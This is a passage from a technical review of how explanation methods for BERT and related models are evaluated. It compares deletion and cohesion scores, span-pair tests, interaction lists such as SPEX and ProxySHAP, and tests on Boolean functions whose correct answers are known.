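LIME's AOPC of 0.134 on BERT is less than a third of the next-lowest score. Chen and colleagues conclude that LIME is "not fully capable of interpreting the deep neural network BERT". LIME was competitive on their LSTM and CNN, where it scored 0.444 and 0.473.

Ju and colleagues also tested BERT on SST-2 and got a very different result. With 20% of the words deleted, LIME's AOPC (multiplied by 100) was 49.7, higher than every other word-level method in their comparison and higher than HEDGE.

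| Method, 20% of words deleted | Chen and colleagues | Ju and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 46.4 | 42.0 |
| L-Shapley | 43.5 | 45.6 |
| HEDGE | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| LIME | 13.4 | 49.7 |

Three of the four methods differ by less than five points between the two studies, but LIME differs by 36. The networks are similar, with accuracies of 92.4% and 91.7%, so the most likely cause is how each study ran LIME, for example how many altered sentences it generated, how it removed words, or how it combined word-piece scores. Whatever the cause, LIME can evidently find words that matter to BERT. Its low score in the HEDGE paper is therefore not evidence that linear word scores are unsuitable for BERT, and HEDGE's large lead over LIME should not count in HEDGE's favour.

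Neither comparison includes a row for randomly chosen words, so readers cannot tell whether a score of 13.4 reflects a weak explanation or no information.

### Deleting groups that need not be adjacent

Ju and colleagues use the groups in the hierarchy to decide which words to remove. They divide a group's score equally among its words and take the highest-scoring groups, skipping any larger group that contains one already chosen. If the last group has more words than the test allows, they pick words from it individually so that every method removes the same number of words. This procedure gives credit for finding words that matter jointly, but it ignores the order in which those words merged.

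Their own method, which drops the adjacency rule, leads by a wide margin in some columns and not at all in another:

| Method, 20% of words removed | SST-2, padding | SST-2, deletion | MNLI, padding | MNLI, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 43.3 | 42.0 | 65.8 | 68.2 |
| LIME | 46.8 | 49.7 | 71.1 | 75.3 |
| HEDGE | 46.7 | 44.1 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Groups without the adjacency rule | 60.6 | 53.7 | 76.3 | 74.8 |

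On SST-2 with padding, the method beats HEDGE by 13.9 points, which sampling error is unlikely to explain. Even if the difference between the methods had a standard deviation of 60 points across the 872 sentences, the 95% interval would be about ±4 points. But the size of the lead depends on the removal rule. The lead over LIME on SST-2 shrinks from 13.8 points with padding to 4.0 with deletion, and on MNLI with deletion LIME is half a point ahead. A method that finds groups by their effect under one removal rule has an advantage when the test uses the same rule.

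A hierarchical method also benefits from trying many groups of words. When leave-one-out supplies the scores, a group's score is how much the probability falls when all its words are removed, which is almost what AOPC measures. A hierarchy over 14 words adds 13 groups to the 14 single words, and the evaluation starts with whichever has the highest score per word. Some of the improvement therefore comes from trying more combinations and choosing those whose removal lowers the probability most per word, regardless of how the groups were formed.

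This may partly explain why randomly merged hierarchies slightly beat flat word scores at some deletion levels on SST-2. The hierarchies of Ju and colleagues beat the random ones on both datasets, so their groups do contain information about BERT.

The 13.9-point gap also doesn't isolate the effect of HEDGE's adjacency rule, because the two methods also differ in how they score words, measure interactions and build the hierarchy. A fairer test compares the unrestricted method with its own neighbours-only version, which scored worse but still beat random merging.

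### Scattering one span

Cohesion is the only one of these scores designed for phrases. On BERT and SST-2, Zhang and colleagues report 0.037 for their trees and 0.033 for their reimplementation of HEDGE. If a shuffle either overturns a confident prediction or leaves it unchanged, a difference of 0.004 means one more overturned prediction per 250 shuffles. They give no interval for it. Their advantage is clearer on other networks:

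| Network on SST-2 | Trees of Zhang and colleagues | HEDGE, reimplemented | HEDGE, original paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.037 | 0.033 | 0.124 |
| ELMo | 0.133 | 0.131 | – |
| CNN | 0.063 | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| LSTM | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| Transformer | 0.012 | 0.008 | – |

The original HEDGE score for BERT is nearly four times the reimplemented one, and higher than the score of the trees that supposedly improve on HEDGE. The reimplementation also scores lower than the original on the LSTM but higher on the CNN, so a constant difference in scale cannot explain the discrepancy.

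Span length is a likely cause. Scattering seven words of a 14-word sentence disturbs it far more than scattering two. Chen and colleagues note that HEDGE's top features can be very long, and their definition of cohesion doesn't include the five-word limit they set for their human annotators. A reimplementation that scores spans a little differently could select much shorter ones and get a lower cohesion score for that reason alone.

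The networks may differ too. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 6,920 sentences, while the version of SST-2 that Devlin and colleagues used has 67,000 training examples. A BERT trained on the larger set, which includes many short phrases, could react differently to scrambled text. Chen and colleagues also used an LSTM with one layer, while Zhang and colleagues used one with two. Separating these causes would require running both methods on the same network and recording the length of every selected span.

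Neither paper compares the selected span with a random span of the same length from the same sentence. This control is essential because scattering any phrase also damages the rest of the sentence, so some of the fall in confidence would occur whichever phrase was chosen. Removing the span joins words that used to be apart, and each word inserted elsewhere can separate neighbours that belonged together. Scrambling the whole sentence would be a second useful control because it shows how much BERT's answer depends on word order.

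Even with these controls, cohesion would measure something other than the interactions in the tree. Those interactions are computed from *v(S)*, which is measured with words missing, whereas cohesion is measured with all the words present but reordered. For example, the formula for "never" and "fails", 1 − 2*n* − 3*f* + 7*nf*, contains an interaction of 7, but a network that followed it regardless of word order would have a cohesion score of zero, because shuffling would never change its output. A network could also be very sensitive to order in a phrase whose words hardly interact under removal.

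The way the papers select the span weakens the connection further. Zhang and colleagues choose the node with the highest Shapley value when it is treated as a single player, and HEDGE chooses the span with the highest margin on its own. Both quantities include the separate effects of the words, so a phrase such as "a brilliant film" can be chosen because of "brilliant" alone, even if its words don't interact.

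Chen and colleagues also use cohesion to compare networks. They infer that BERT uses context more than the LSTM and the CNN do, because it scored much higher. Zhang and colleagues' trees rank the networks differently, with the CNN well above BERT and the LSTM almost level with it. The scored spans differ between networks, so neither ranking is good evidence of which network depends more on phrases.

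### Words, word pairs and span pairs

Comparing words fairly with larger units requires removing the same amount of text for each. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) controlled for this in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*. They fine-tuned BERT and BART, an encoder-decoder model, on SNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence. Both tasks have two-part inputs, and each word pair or span pair links one part to the other.

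They scored words and word pairs using Shapley values, attention weights and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients add up a model's gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. To get span pairs, they treated the word pairs as links in a network, used a clustering algorithm to find densely connected groups, and took runs of neighbouring words from each group. They then counted the distinct words in the top three span pairs and gave the other explanations the same number of words. To measure comprehensiveness, they replaced these words with mask tokens and checked whether the predicted class changed, and to measure sufficiency, they masked everything else instead.

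Two models, two datasets and three techniques make twelve comparisons:

| Test | Words best | Word pairs best | Span pairs best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Sun and colleagues suggest that spans bring in neighbouring words that contribute little to the prediction. When explanations are limited to the same number of words, these words displace more important ones, which lowers comprehensiveness. When the span is the only text left, the same words make it more coherent and help the model reach its original answer. On FEVER, however, word pairs and span pairs did little or no better than randomly chosen text on sufficiency, so ranking first there means little. It is also unclear whether a higher or lower sufficiency score is better. The formula gives a 1 when the prediction stays the same, which makes higher better, but lower is better according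 to the captions of the result plots.

Both tests reduce the explanation to a set of words. Two explanations that select the same words but pair them differently get the same score, so a high score does not confirm any particular pairing.

Sun and colleagues' word-pair score also differs from interaction as defined for trees. Their Shapley-based score averages how much each word contributes when the other is already present. Suppose "brilliant" and "funny" each add 3 to the model's score whether or not the other is there. Each word comes after the other in half of all orders, so each contribution is 3/2, and the pair scores 1.5 although its interaction is zero. A pair can therefore rank highly because it contains two important words. The comparison helps in choosing which units to show a reader, but it doesn't measure the value of interaction scores.

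Their simulatability test asks whether an explanation helps another model to imitate the explained one. They trained an agent with the same architecture to reproduce BERT's predictions, once from the plain input and once with the explanation marked in the text. The plain agent reached an F1 score of 84.7 on SNLI and 80.0 on FEVER. The explanations raised these scores by the following amounts:

| Dataset and technique | Words | Word pairs | Span pairs |
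|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Shapley | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| SNLI, attention | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| SNLI, integrated gradients | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| FEVER, Shapley | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| FEVER, attention | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| FEVER, integrated gradients | 1.7 | 4.3 | 5.1 |

When Sun and colleagues marked the explanation inside the input text, span pairs helped BERT most in five of the six comparisons. When they appended the explanation to the end of the input instead, span pairs led in only two of the six. For BART, span pairs led in five of six with markers and in all six with appended text. The advantage of spans is less secure for BERT than it appears from the overall totals.

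The agent sees the full input and an explanation of the prediction it has to guess. If the explanations tend to highlight negations when BERT predicts "contradiction", the agent can learn this pattern and infer the prediction from the highlighting. Better guesses with explanations therefore show that the explanations carry information about BERT's prediction, but not that they would help anyone predict what BERT outputs after a word is removed.

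Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this study unchanged and adds a caution that removal tests may shift the input distribution, take away useful context, or detect only one kind of dependence between an explanation and a prediction. The thesis recommends treating these tests as specific diagnostics and reading them alongside other properties.

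### Phrase scores for a hate-speech classifier

Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, applied a different phrase-scoring method to a BERT model that detects hate speech. The model was trained on HateXplain, a set of social-media posts in which annotators marked the words that justified the label. As with LS-Tree, a grammatical parser supplies the tree, so only the scores are claims about BERT.

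Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG) moves the input in a straight line from a blank baseline to the real text. For each phrase in the parse, it measures the slope of BERT's output in the direction of that phrase's words and averages the slope along the line. It then takes the absolute values of these averages and rescales them to sum to 1 over all phrases. The result for each phrase is called its dividend, and a phrase's importance is the sum of its own dividend and those of all phrases inside it.

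For single words, IDG agreed best with the human annotations but was less faithful than integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of Shapley-based methods. A reader who chose the most sensible-looking explanations would therefore have picked the least faithful of the three methods. For phrases, Ballestero Ribó reports that IDG was highly faithful, as measured by versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency adapted to phrases and corrected for bias.

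A correction like this is necessary because IDG defines importance so that a phrase never scores lower than any phrase inside it, and the whole sentence always scores 1. The highest-scoring phrases therefore tend to be long, and removing a long phrase usually lowers the model's confidence more than removing a short one. Removing random phrases of the same length would again be the most convincing control.

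High faithfulness at the phrase level would also not establish that IDG detects interactions. For the function *f* = *a* + *b*, with both inputs moving from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 in the direction of either input and √2 in their joint direction. After rescaling, the pair's dividend is √2/(2 + √2) = 0.41, larger than the 0.29 of each input, although the inputs do not interact and the pair's Harsanyi dividend is zero. IDG also never assigns a negative dividend, so it can show that two words are redundant only through a separately displayed sign, which describes the direction of the phrase's effect. Its phrase scores are better understood as measures of joint influence than of interaction.

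### When the metrics disagree, and how high a score could go

In the HEDGE paper's results for BERT, leave-one-out ranks second of seven methods by AOPC but sixth by log-odds. Both measures use the same ranking of words, but AOPC deletes the words and averages probabilities, while log-odds replaces them with padding tokens and averages logarithms. The paper doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. HEDGE ranks first on both measures, but the order of the other methods depends on the measure.

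The results for span pairs show a deeper disagreement, because comprehensiveness measures whether BERT needs the chosen words, while sufficiency measures whether those words are enough for it. An average of the two would hide this difference. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a similar lack of agreement for chain-of-thought explanations, the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. It describes training three models so that their reasoning scored better on one faithfulness metric, then testing them on others. Among the metrics that alter the input or the written reasoning, improvements on one usually did not carry over to the rest. These explanations are very different from trees over BERT's input, but the result is a further reason to read a high score as evidence only for the property tested.

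A separate problem is that the highest possible AOPC varies between sentences and between networks. HEDGE's AOPC on IMDB, a set of longer film reviews, is 0.783 for the LSTM and 0.411 for BERT. As with the masking scores of Crothers and colleagues, the lower figure does not necessarily mean a worse explanation, because BERT's answers may change little when almost any 20% of the words are removed. The thesis cites Edin and colleagues (2025), who normalise AOPC so that scores can be compared across models and individual inputs.

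One way to normalise is to find the smallest and largest falls that any choice of the same number of words could produce, and rescale the method's score so that these become 0 and 1. This can also change the ranking of methods on a single network. Suppose the possible falls range from 0 to 0.9 for one sentence and from 0 to 0.1 for another. A method that scores 0.9 and 0 averages 0.45, while a method that scores 0.7 and 0.1 averages 0.40. After normalisation the averages are 0.50 and 0.89, because the second method produced most of the possible fall on the first sentence and all of it on the second.

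One can find these limits for short sentences by trying every combination of words, since there are only 364 ways to remove three words from a 14-word sentence. The existing results give a bound for SST-2 with padding, where the word groups found by Ju and colleagues produce a fall of 60.6 with the same number of words removed. HEDGE's fall of 46.7 is therefore at most 77% of the largest possible.

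## How much of the output a few interactions reproduce

Several groups have directly tested how well an explanation predicts the model's outputs, which deletion and shuffling scores don't measure. Instead of a tree, they use a list of word sets that need not be adjacent or nested. They add up the values of the sets that apply to a given mask and compare the total with the model's output. This work is the strongest evidence that interactions capture something about BERT-like models, although the lists have many more entries than a tree has nodes.

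### A match that the definition guarantees

The Harsanyi dividends *d(T)* of all subsets *T* of *S* add up to *v(S)*, a property known as universal matching. The proof takes two lines:

Σ *d(T)* over *T* ⊆ *S* = Σ *v(L)* · [Σ (−1)^(|*T*| − |*L*|) over all *T* with *L* ⊆ *T* ⊆ *S*], summed over *L* ⊆ *S*

= Σ *v(L)* · (1 − 1)^(|*S*| − |*L*|), summed over *L* ⊆ *S*, = *v(S)*.

The first line substitutes the definition of the dividend and swaps the order of summation. In the second line, the power is 0 for every *L* smaller than *S* and 1 for *L* = *S*, so only *v(S)* remains.

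The proof shows that all 2ⁿ dividends together exactly reproduce any table of outputs, even random numbers, so an exact match is no evidence about BERT. The empirical claim is that a small fraction of the dividends reproduces nearly all the outputs.

*Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* tests this claim with more kinds of terms. Its AND interactions are dividends, which count only when all their words are present. Its OR interactions count when at least one of their words is present. For example, either "boring" or "disappointing" may be enough to make a review negative. Representing an OR among ten words takes 1,023 dividends but only one OR interaction, so allowing both kinds can make the list much shorter.

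To use both kinds of term, the researchers split each output into *v(T)*/2 + γ*_T* for the AND terms and *v(T)*/2 − γ*_T* for the OR terms. The match is exact whatever value γ*_T* takes for each mask. The researchers look for the values that minimise the sum of the terms' absolute values, which favours lists with few large terms.

### Fifteen tokens on BERT-base

The study's fullest test on BERT-base used SST-2 sentences of 15 tokens and treated every token as a variable, which gives 32,768 masks and 65,536 candidate terms. The researchers added up only the large terms and compared the total with the log-odds of the correct label on every mask. They report a good fit but show it only in a plot. They don't state in the text how many terms they used or how large the error was, so it is unclear whether 50 terms or 5,000 reproduced the outputs.

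The terms were also computed from the same 32,768 outputs used to judge the fit, so the test measures how well the terms compress those outputs, not how well they predict outputs on unseen masks. A close fit can still be informative if we know the list of terms is short, since 100 terms could not closely reproduce 32,768 unrelated numbers.

A cutoff for large dividends also doesn't establish how much of the output they reproduce. In other experiments, the study counts a dividend as large if it exceeds 5% of the largest one. With ten tokens, 50 large dividends would leave 973 small ones. If each small dividend were 1% of the largest and all had the same sign, together they would add almost ten times the largest dividend to the full sentence's score.

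Dividends of large sets are also very sensitive to small changes in the outputs. The dividend of *k* words is a signed sum of 2^*k* outputs. If each output has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the dividend's standard deviation is 2^(*k*/2) · σ, or 32σ for ten words. BERT gives the same output every time, but its small, irregular responses to blank tokens have a similar effect. To remove such noise, the researchers let each output deviate by up to 2% of the gap between the scores for the full and the empty sentence. A ten-word dividend combines 1,024 outputs, so these deviations could change it by up to about 20 times the gap. An adjustment that hardly affects prediction can therefore add a large interaction to the list or remove one.

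Most of the study's results on SST-2 cover at most ten tokens per sentence. The researchers skipped words with no clear bearing on sentiment, chose ten of the rest at random if more than ten remained, and left the unselected words in place. They acknowledge that when they select only *t* of a sentence's *n* tokens, the terms explain what the network does with those *t* tokens, not with the whole sentence.

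In the invented example "never really fails", if "never" is not among the selected words, it stays in the sentence under every mask. The four remaining scores are −1 with neither of the other words, −1 with "really", 2 with "fails" and 3 with both. The resulting list of interactions reproduces all four scores exactly, but it contains no interaction with "never" and gives "fails" a dividend of 3, making it look like strong praise.

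### What the sparsity proof assumes

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) argues that short lists of interactions are normal for well-trained networks. The paper comes from Quanshi Zhang's group in Shanghai, which also produced the study of AND and OR interactions and developed the interaction trees. Its proof applies to networks of any architecture whose outputs meet three conditions. In the table, *u(m)* is the average score with *m* words kept, minus the score of the empty sentence.

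| Condition | In "never really fails" |
|---|---|
| Sets larger than some size *M*, below the number of words, have no interaction | fails: all three words have a dividend of 1 |
| *u(m)* never falls as *m* grows | fails: the averages are 0, −1, −0.33 and 3 |
| For *m′* below *m*, *u(m′)* is at least (*m′*/*m*)^*p* · *u(m)*, for some constant *p* | fails for every *p*, because *u*(1) is negative |

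Part of the bound follows from counting. If a dividend is large when its absolute value is at least τ, the number of large dividends of size *k* is at most the sum of the absolute values of all dividends of that size, divided by τ. The three conditions limit only the signed sum, which is smaller when positive and negative dividends cancel, so Ren and colleagues also divide by η, the share that remains after cancellation. If positive dividends add up to 5 and negative ones to −4.9, η is about 0.01 and the bound is about a hundred times looser than without cancellation. A film review with both praise and criticism could easily come close to this. Calculating η also requires the dividends that the theorem is meant to count.

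Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three large language models, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. The average output rose as required for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences. The models averaged 29 to 51 large dividends per sentence, out of 1,024, while the theoretical bound averaged 184 to 293. Ren and colleagues set *M* to 9 for this comparison, so the first condition excluded only the interaction among all ten words.

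These checks did not include BERT, and an ordinary fine-tuned BERT may not meet the conditions, for two reasons. Negation can make the average output fall before it rises, as in the example. The conditions also assume that the network works properly on incomplete inputs, but RoBERTa failed Madsen and colleagues' test of this after ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers can check the averages for a particular sentence by running BERT on a few thousand masked versions of it.

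A model that failed the conditions could still have a short list. In the language models, sentences that violated the second condition had only 43 to 80 large dividends on average. Ren and colleagues also describe functions that need long lists, including an OR among many inputs and a score that depends on whether the number of words kept is odd or even. The theorem thus makes short lists plausible for some networks, but for BERT the number of terms and the prediction error have to be measured.

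### How SPEX finds the terms

Kang and colleagues fit their surrogate to one collection of masks and test it on another. They use Fourier terms instead of dividends. The term for a set *S* adds its coefficient *F(S)* when an even number of the set's words are present and subtracts it when the number is odd:

*v(T)* = Σ *F(S)* · (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*|, summed over all sets *S*.

Each Fourier coefficient is an average over all 2ⁿ outputs, with these signs attached. Averaging shrinks independent disturbances in the outputs, while computing a dividend can amplify them. If the disturbances for a ten-word sentence have standard deviation σ, they give every Fourier coefficient a standard deviation of σ/32, compared with 32σ for the dividend of all ten words.

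R² can also be computed directly from the Fourier coefficients. When every mask is equally likely, the R² of a list of terms is the sum of their squared coefficients divided by the sum for all sets, leaving out the constant. In "never really fails", the coefficients are 1.375 for "never" and "fails" together, −0.875 for "never" and −0.375 for "fails". The other four are ±0.125, so a list of the first three terms and the constant has an R² of 0.98.

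A sentence of 30 words has more than a billion coefficients, so SPEX must find the large ones without computing them all:

1. It draws eight random sets of words and combines them in all 256 possible ways. In each combination, a word is kept if it belongs to an odd number of the chosen sets. This gives a block of 256 masks.
2. It runs the model on the block and applies a Fourier transform to the 256 outputs. The result is 256 bins, each containing the sum of many coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one of them.
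3. It repeats the block with certain words flipped, removing those that were kept and keeping those that were removed. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of flipped words. The coefficient for "never" and "fails" changes sign when only "never" is flipped, but not when both words are.
4. It reads the set from the pattern of sign changes. An error-correcting code, of a kind once common in digital communication, determines which words to flip. The decoder can then recover the set even when smaller coefficients in the same bin distort some of the signs.
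5. It subtracts each coefficient it has found from the bins that contain it. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its bin, so the decoding starts again and continues until it finds nothing more.

SPEX uses three such blocks because two coefficients that share a bin in one block usually fall into different bins in another. For reviews of 12 to 36 words, the standard setting uses 28 versions of each block, for a total of 3 × 28 × 256 = 21,504 masks. The decoder works best for sets of up to about five words. The surrogate is the sum of the terms found, and it gives a prediction for every mask.

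Short sentences don't need this method. Kang and colleagues note that the LASSO can fit all Fourier terms up to a modest size, and that this usually predicts better than fitting AND terms.

### The results on DistilBERT

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a version of BERT with half as many layers. They used 160 film reviews, 20 in each of eight length groups, and replaced removed words with the unknown-word token. The value *v* was the score for the positive class. For each review, they measured R² on 10,000 random masks and compared SPEX with formulas that contain only single words, all pairs, or all sets of up to three words. The table gives average R² when those formulas are fitted with equal weight on every mask.

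| Words in the review | Words only | Up to pairs | Up to triples | SPEX | Terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 370 |
| 16–31 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 209 |
| 32–63 | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | 0.93 | 150 |
| 64–127 | 0.66 | – | – | 0.87 | 118 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | – | – | 0.82 | 114 |
| 256–511 | 0.62 | – | – | 0.76 | 100 |
| 512–1013 | 0.61 | – | – | 0.73 | 86 |
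| 1024–2047 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.71 | 82 |

The perfect score in the first row is the least informative. For reviews of up to 14 words, SPEX used more training masks than there are possible masks, so most of the test masks were probably in the training set. The surrogates for these reviews also kept an average of 37% of all possible terms. Keeping the largest 37% of the Fourier coefficients of a table of random numbers would already give an R² of about 0.85 on that table. Unfortunately, these reviews are the closest in length to the SST-2 sentences for which people draw trees.

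The evidence is stronger for longer reviews. A 24-word review has almost 17 million possible masks, so the 21,504 training masks include hardly any of the test masks. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, SPEX reaches 0.97 with about 209 terms. A formula with all words and pairs averages 0.93 in the same group and needs 301 terms for a 24-word review. For a 48-word review, that formula needs 1,177 terms. In that review's length group, it averages 0.90, while SPEX averages 0.93 with about 150 terms. These comparisons show that a formula can leave out most pairs and still predict well.

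Single words account for much of the output. Fitted word weights reach an R² of 0.75 for reviews of 16 to 31 words, and adding pairs closes 72% of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Raw Shapley values again do far worse than fitted weights. Their R² falls from 0.62 for the shortest group of reviews to −17.31 for the longest.

In the longest reviews, SPEX uses fewer terms than the review has words, yet it predicts the model's output better than an explanation that gives each word its own weight. It still leaves 29% of the variance unexplained. R² alone doesn't show whether the rest consists of many small effects or of large ones that the decoder missed.

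How much of the output interactions explain also depends on the task. Kang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, a generative model, on questions about several documents by removing whole sentences. With 8 to 15 sentences, an additive formula scored 0.38 and SPEX scored 0.87. On questions that require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, SPEX scored between 0.48 and 0.67. Good results on film reviews are therefore weak evidence about CoLA, where a single word can make a sentence unacceptable.

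For this classifier and this removal rule, a few hundred terms predict the score of a review with about half its words removed much better than word weights do. This isn't evidence that the interactions form a tree, because the sets can overlap freely and join distant words. The averages come from only 20 reviews per group. Because the test masks are uniform, the results are weak evidence about the effect of removing only one or two words.

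### Learning the formula from decision trees

SPEX needs thousands of masks, all fixed in advance. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, first trains an ordinary prediction model on the masked outputs and then reads the interactions from that model. The model consists of many small decision trees that together predict *v*. These are unrelated to interaction trees over a sentence. Each decision tree tests a series of conditions, such as whether "never" is present and then whether "fails" is present, and ends in a leaf with a number.

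If a leaf contributes *c* when all words in a set *R* are present and all words in a set *L* are absent, it adds *c* · (−1)^|*U*| to the dividend of *R* ∪ *U* for every subset *U* of *L*. For example, a leaf that contributes −2 when "fails" is present and "never" is absent adds −2 to the dividend of "fails" and +2 to the dividend of the pair. Only words on the same path through a tree can interact, so shallow trees produce short lists of interactions.

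*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) improves the second step. ProxySPEX converts its trees into Fourier coefficients, which can take time that grows exponentially with the depth of the trees, so it has to cut the conversion short. The paper's method, ProxySHAP, calculates the interaction scores directly from the leaves in time that grows only with the size of the trees. It computes Shapley interactions and also Banzhaf interactions, which give every context equal weight.

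Interactions calculated exactly on the trees still describe the trees, not the network. ProxySHAP can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the difference between the network's outputs and the trees' predictions, but the correction has its own sampling error. For Shapley interactions of *k* words, with *k* at least 2, the bound on the correction's variance grows with *n*^(*k* − 1) divided by the number of masks, so going from pairs to triples in a 14-word sentence multiplies the bound by 14. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units, or when the number of masks is far above *n*^(*k* − 1).

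Across 54 datasets, including some with text, ProxySHAP estimated interaction scores with less error than ProxySPEX and other methods, often by orders of magnitude. This error is the distance to the exact scores, not to the network's outputs. Even exact Shapley interaction scores don't add up to a prediction of *v*, so better estimates make an index more reliable but don't make it a better surrogate.

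The test closest to BERT used CLIP, which compares the output of a text encoder with that of an image encoder. Thies and colleagues explained 200 pairs of images and captions, each with about 60 to 72 units, of which 10 to 30 were text tokens. They inserted and deleted units in order of importance and measured the gap between the resulting curves. For a given number of model runs, ProxySHAP without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX or the linear regression from Baniecki and colleagues' earlier work on CLIP. Comparing the methods by R² led to a similar conclusion. Adding the correction did not help here and took about ten times as long. Because CLIP's score always depends on the image as well, the result doesn't show how well a few word sets would predict a BERT sentiment classifier's output.

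### One set of outputs, several lists of interactions

Two formulas can reproduce the same outputs with different interactions. In the earlier example, *v* is 1 if at least two of three praising words are present and 0 otherwise. Both columns below reproduce all eight outputs exactly.

| Set | Harsanyi dividend | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| no words | 0 | 0.5 |
| each single word | 0 | −0.25 |
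| each pair | 1 | 0 |
| all three | −2 | 0.25 |

The dividends show an interaction between every pair of words and no effect of any word by itself, while the Fourier coefficients show the reverse. Both lists are correct because they measure interactions in different contexts. A dividend measures an interaction with all other words absent, where each pair has an effect of +1. A Fourier coefficient, apart from a factor of (−2)^|*S*|, is the average interaction over all contexts. For each pair, this average is zero because the effect is +1 without the third word and −1 with it.

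The length of the list also depends on the formula. Suppose a three-word phrase adds 8 to the score when it is complete and nothing otherwise. The list of dividends has one entry, but the Fourier list contains all eight sets, including the empty one, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1. If we drop the three-word Fourier term, the terms for single words and pairs still reach an R² of 6/7, or about 0.86. The classifier could therefore respond to longer phrases despite the high scores for pairs in the DistilBERT results.

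Allowing both AND and OR terms adds more freedom. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* gives the example

*f* = (*x*₁ and *x*₂ and *x*₃) + (*x*₂ and *x*₃) + (*x*₃ and *x*₄) + (*x*₄ or *x*₅).

One can describe it with three AND terms and one OR term, or with six AND terms, because "*x*₄ or *x*₅" equals *x*₄ + *x*₅ − *x*₄*x*₅.

The same study tested this on BERT-base by extracting interactions twice from the same model and sentences, changing only the random starting values of γ. Among the 100 largest terms of each kind, only 10.9% of the AND terms and 16.2% of the OR terms appeared in both runs. For BERT-large, the overlap was 17.8% and 20.9%. If the sentences had ten variables, two random choices of 100 sets from the 1,024 possible would overlap by 9.8% on average, so the AND terms for BERT-base would be barely more consistent than chance.

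The researchers attribute the difference to local minima with similar values. But a sum of absolute values of linear expressions is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. Either many different lists are equally short, or the optimiser stopped before it had removed the effect of the random start. The second problem would be easier to fix. Repeating the extraction with a standard linear-programming solver would help to show which explanation is right.

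The researchers try to remedy this by favouring interactions that different networks share. In one example with ten tokens, BERT-base and BERT-large shared 16 of their 50 largest terms when the researchers looked only for short lists, and 25 when they also rewarded agreement. They regard the shared terms as more faithful. Some increase was to be expected, because the method can choose γ freely and uses that choice to bring the two lists closer together. Agreement between networks is also different from faithfulness, since one network may rely on an interaction that the other never learned.

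Some quantities are the same in every exact formula. In "never really fails", the interaction between "never" and "fails" with "really" present is 6, and it depends on only four outputs. It equals 5 + 1 when computed from the dividends and 4 × (1.375 + 0.125) when computed from the Fourier coefficients. If an explanation reports such an interaction and names the words that were present, anyone can check it by running BERT four times.

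## Testing the methods where the right answer is known

Running BERT four times can confirm a single interaction, but it can't show whether a method has found the right word sets and grouped them correctly. Checking that requires a list of the true interactions, which nobody can write for BERT. Researchers therefore test their methods on systems whose rules they chose.

A network trained on data generated by a known rule may not learn that rule. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) therefore treats the rule behind the data and the rule the network learned as separate ground truths, and *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that an interaction may exist only in the fitted model. The second study tests each method first on the true function, where any error comes from the explanation method, and then on models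 fitted to noisy samples from that function, which may have learned something else.

### Two thousand Boolean functions

Zhang and colleagues work at the first level. They wrote 2,048 functions of 11 binary variables. In half of them, AND joins the variables within each group and OR joins the groups, as in (*a* and *b*) or (*c* and *d*). In the other half, AND and OR are swapped. They built a tree for each function and compared the tree's groups with the function's true groups. Recall is the share of true groups that appear in the tree, precision is the share of the tree's groups that are true, and F1 combines the two.

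| Method | F1, AND within groups | F1, OR within groups | Average F1 | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees of Zhang and colleagues | 45.0 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 97.8 |
| HEDGE | 46.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 49.9 |
| Merging the pair with the largest interaction | 46.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 49.9 |
| Merging the pair with the largest absolute interaction | 29.8 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 61.3 |
| Random trees | – | – | 13.2 | 27.8 |

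An F1 of 45 is better than it looks because no binary tree can reach 100 here, so the recall column is more useful. Suppose the true groups contain three, four and four variables. The true tree then has four inner nodes, one for each group and one for the root. A binary tree over the same 11 variables always has ten, because each node joins only two branches. Even if it contains all four true nodes, its precision is only 4/10 and its F1 is 57. HEDGE found 99.8% of the true groups in the first half of the functions and still scored an F1 of only 46.0, so the highest possible F1 for the whole set is probably close to that.

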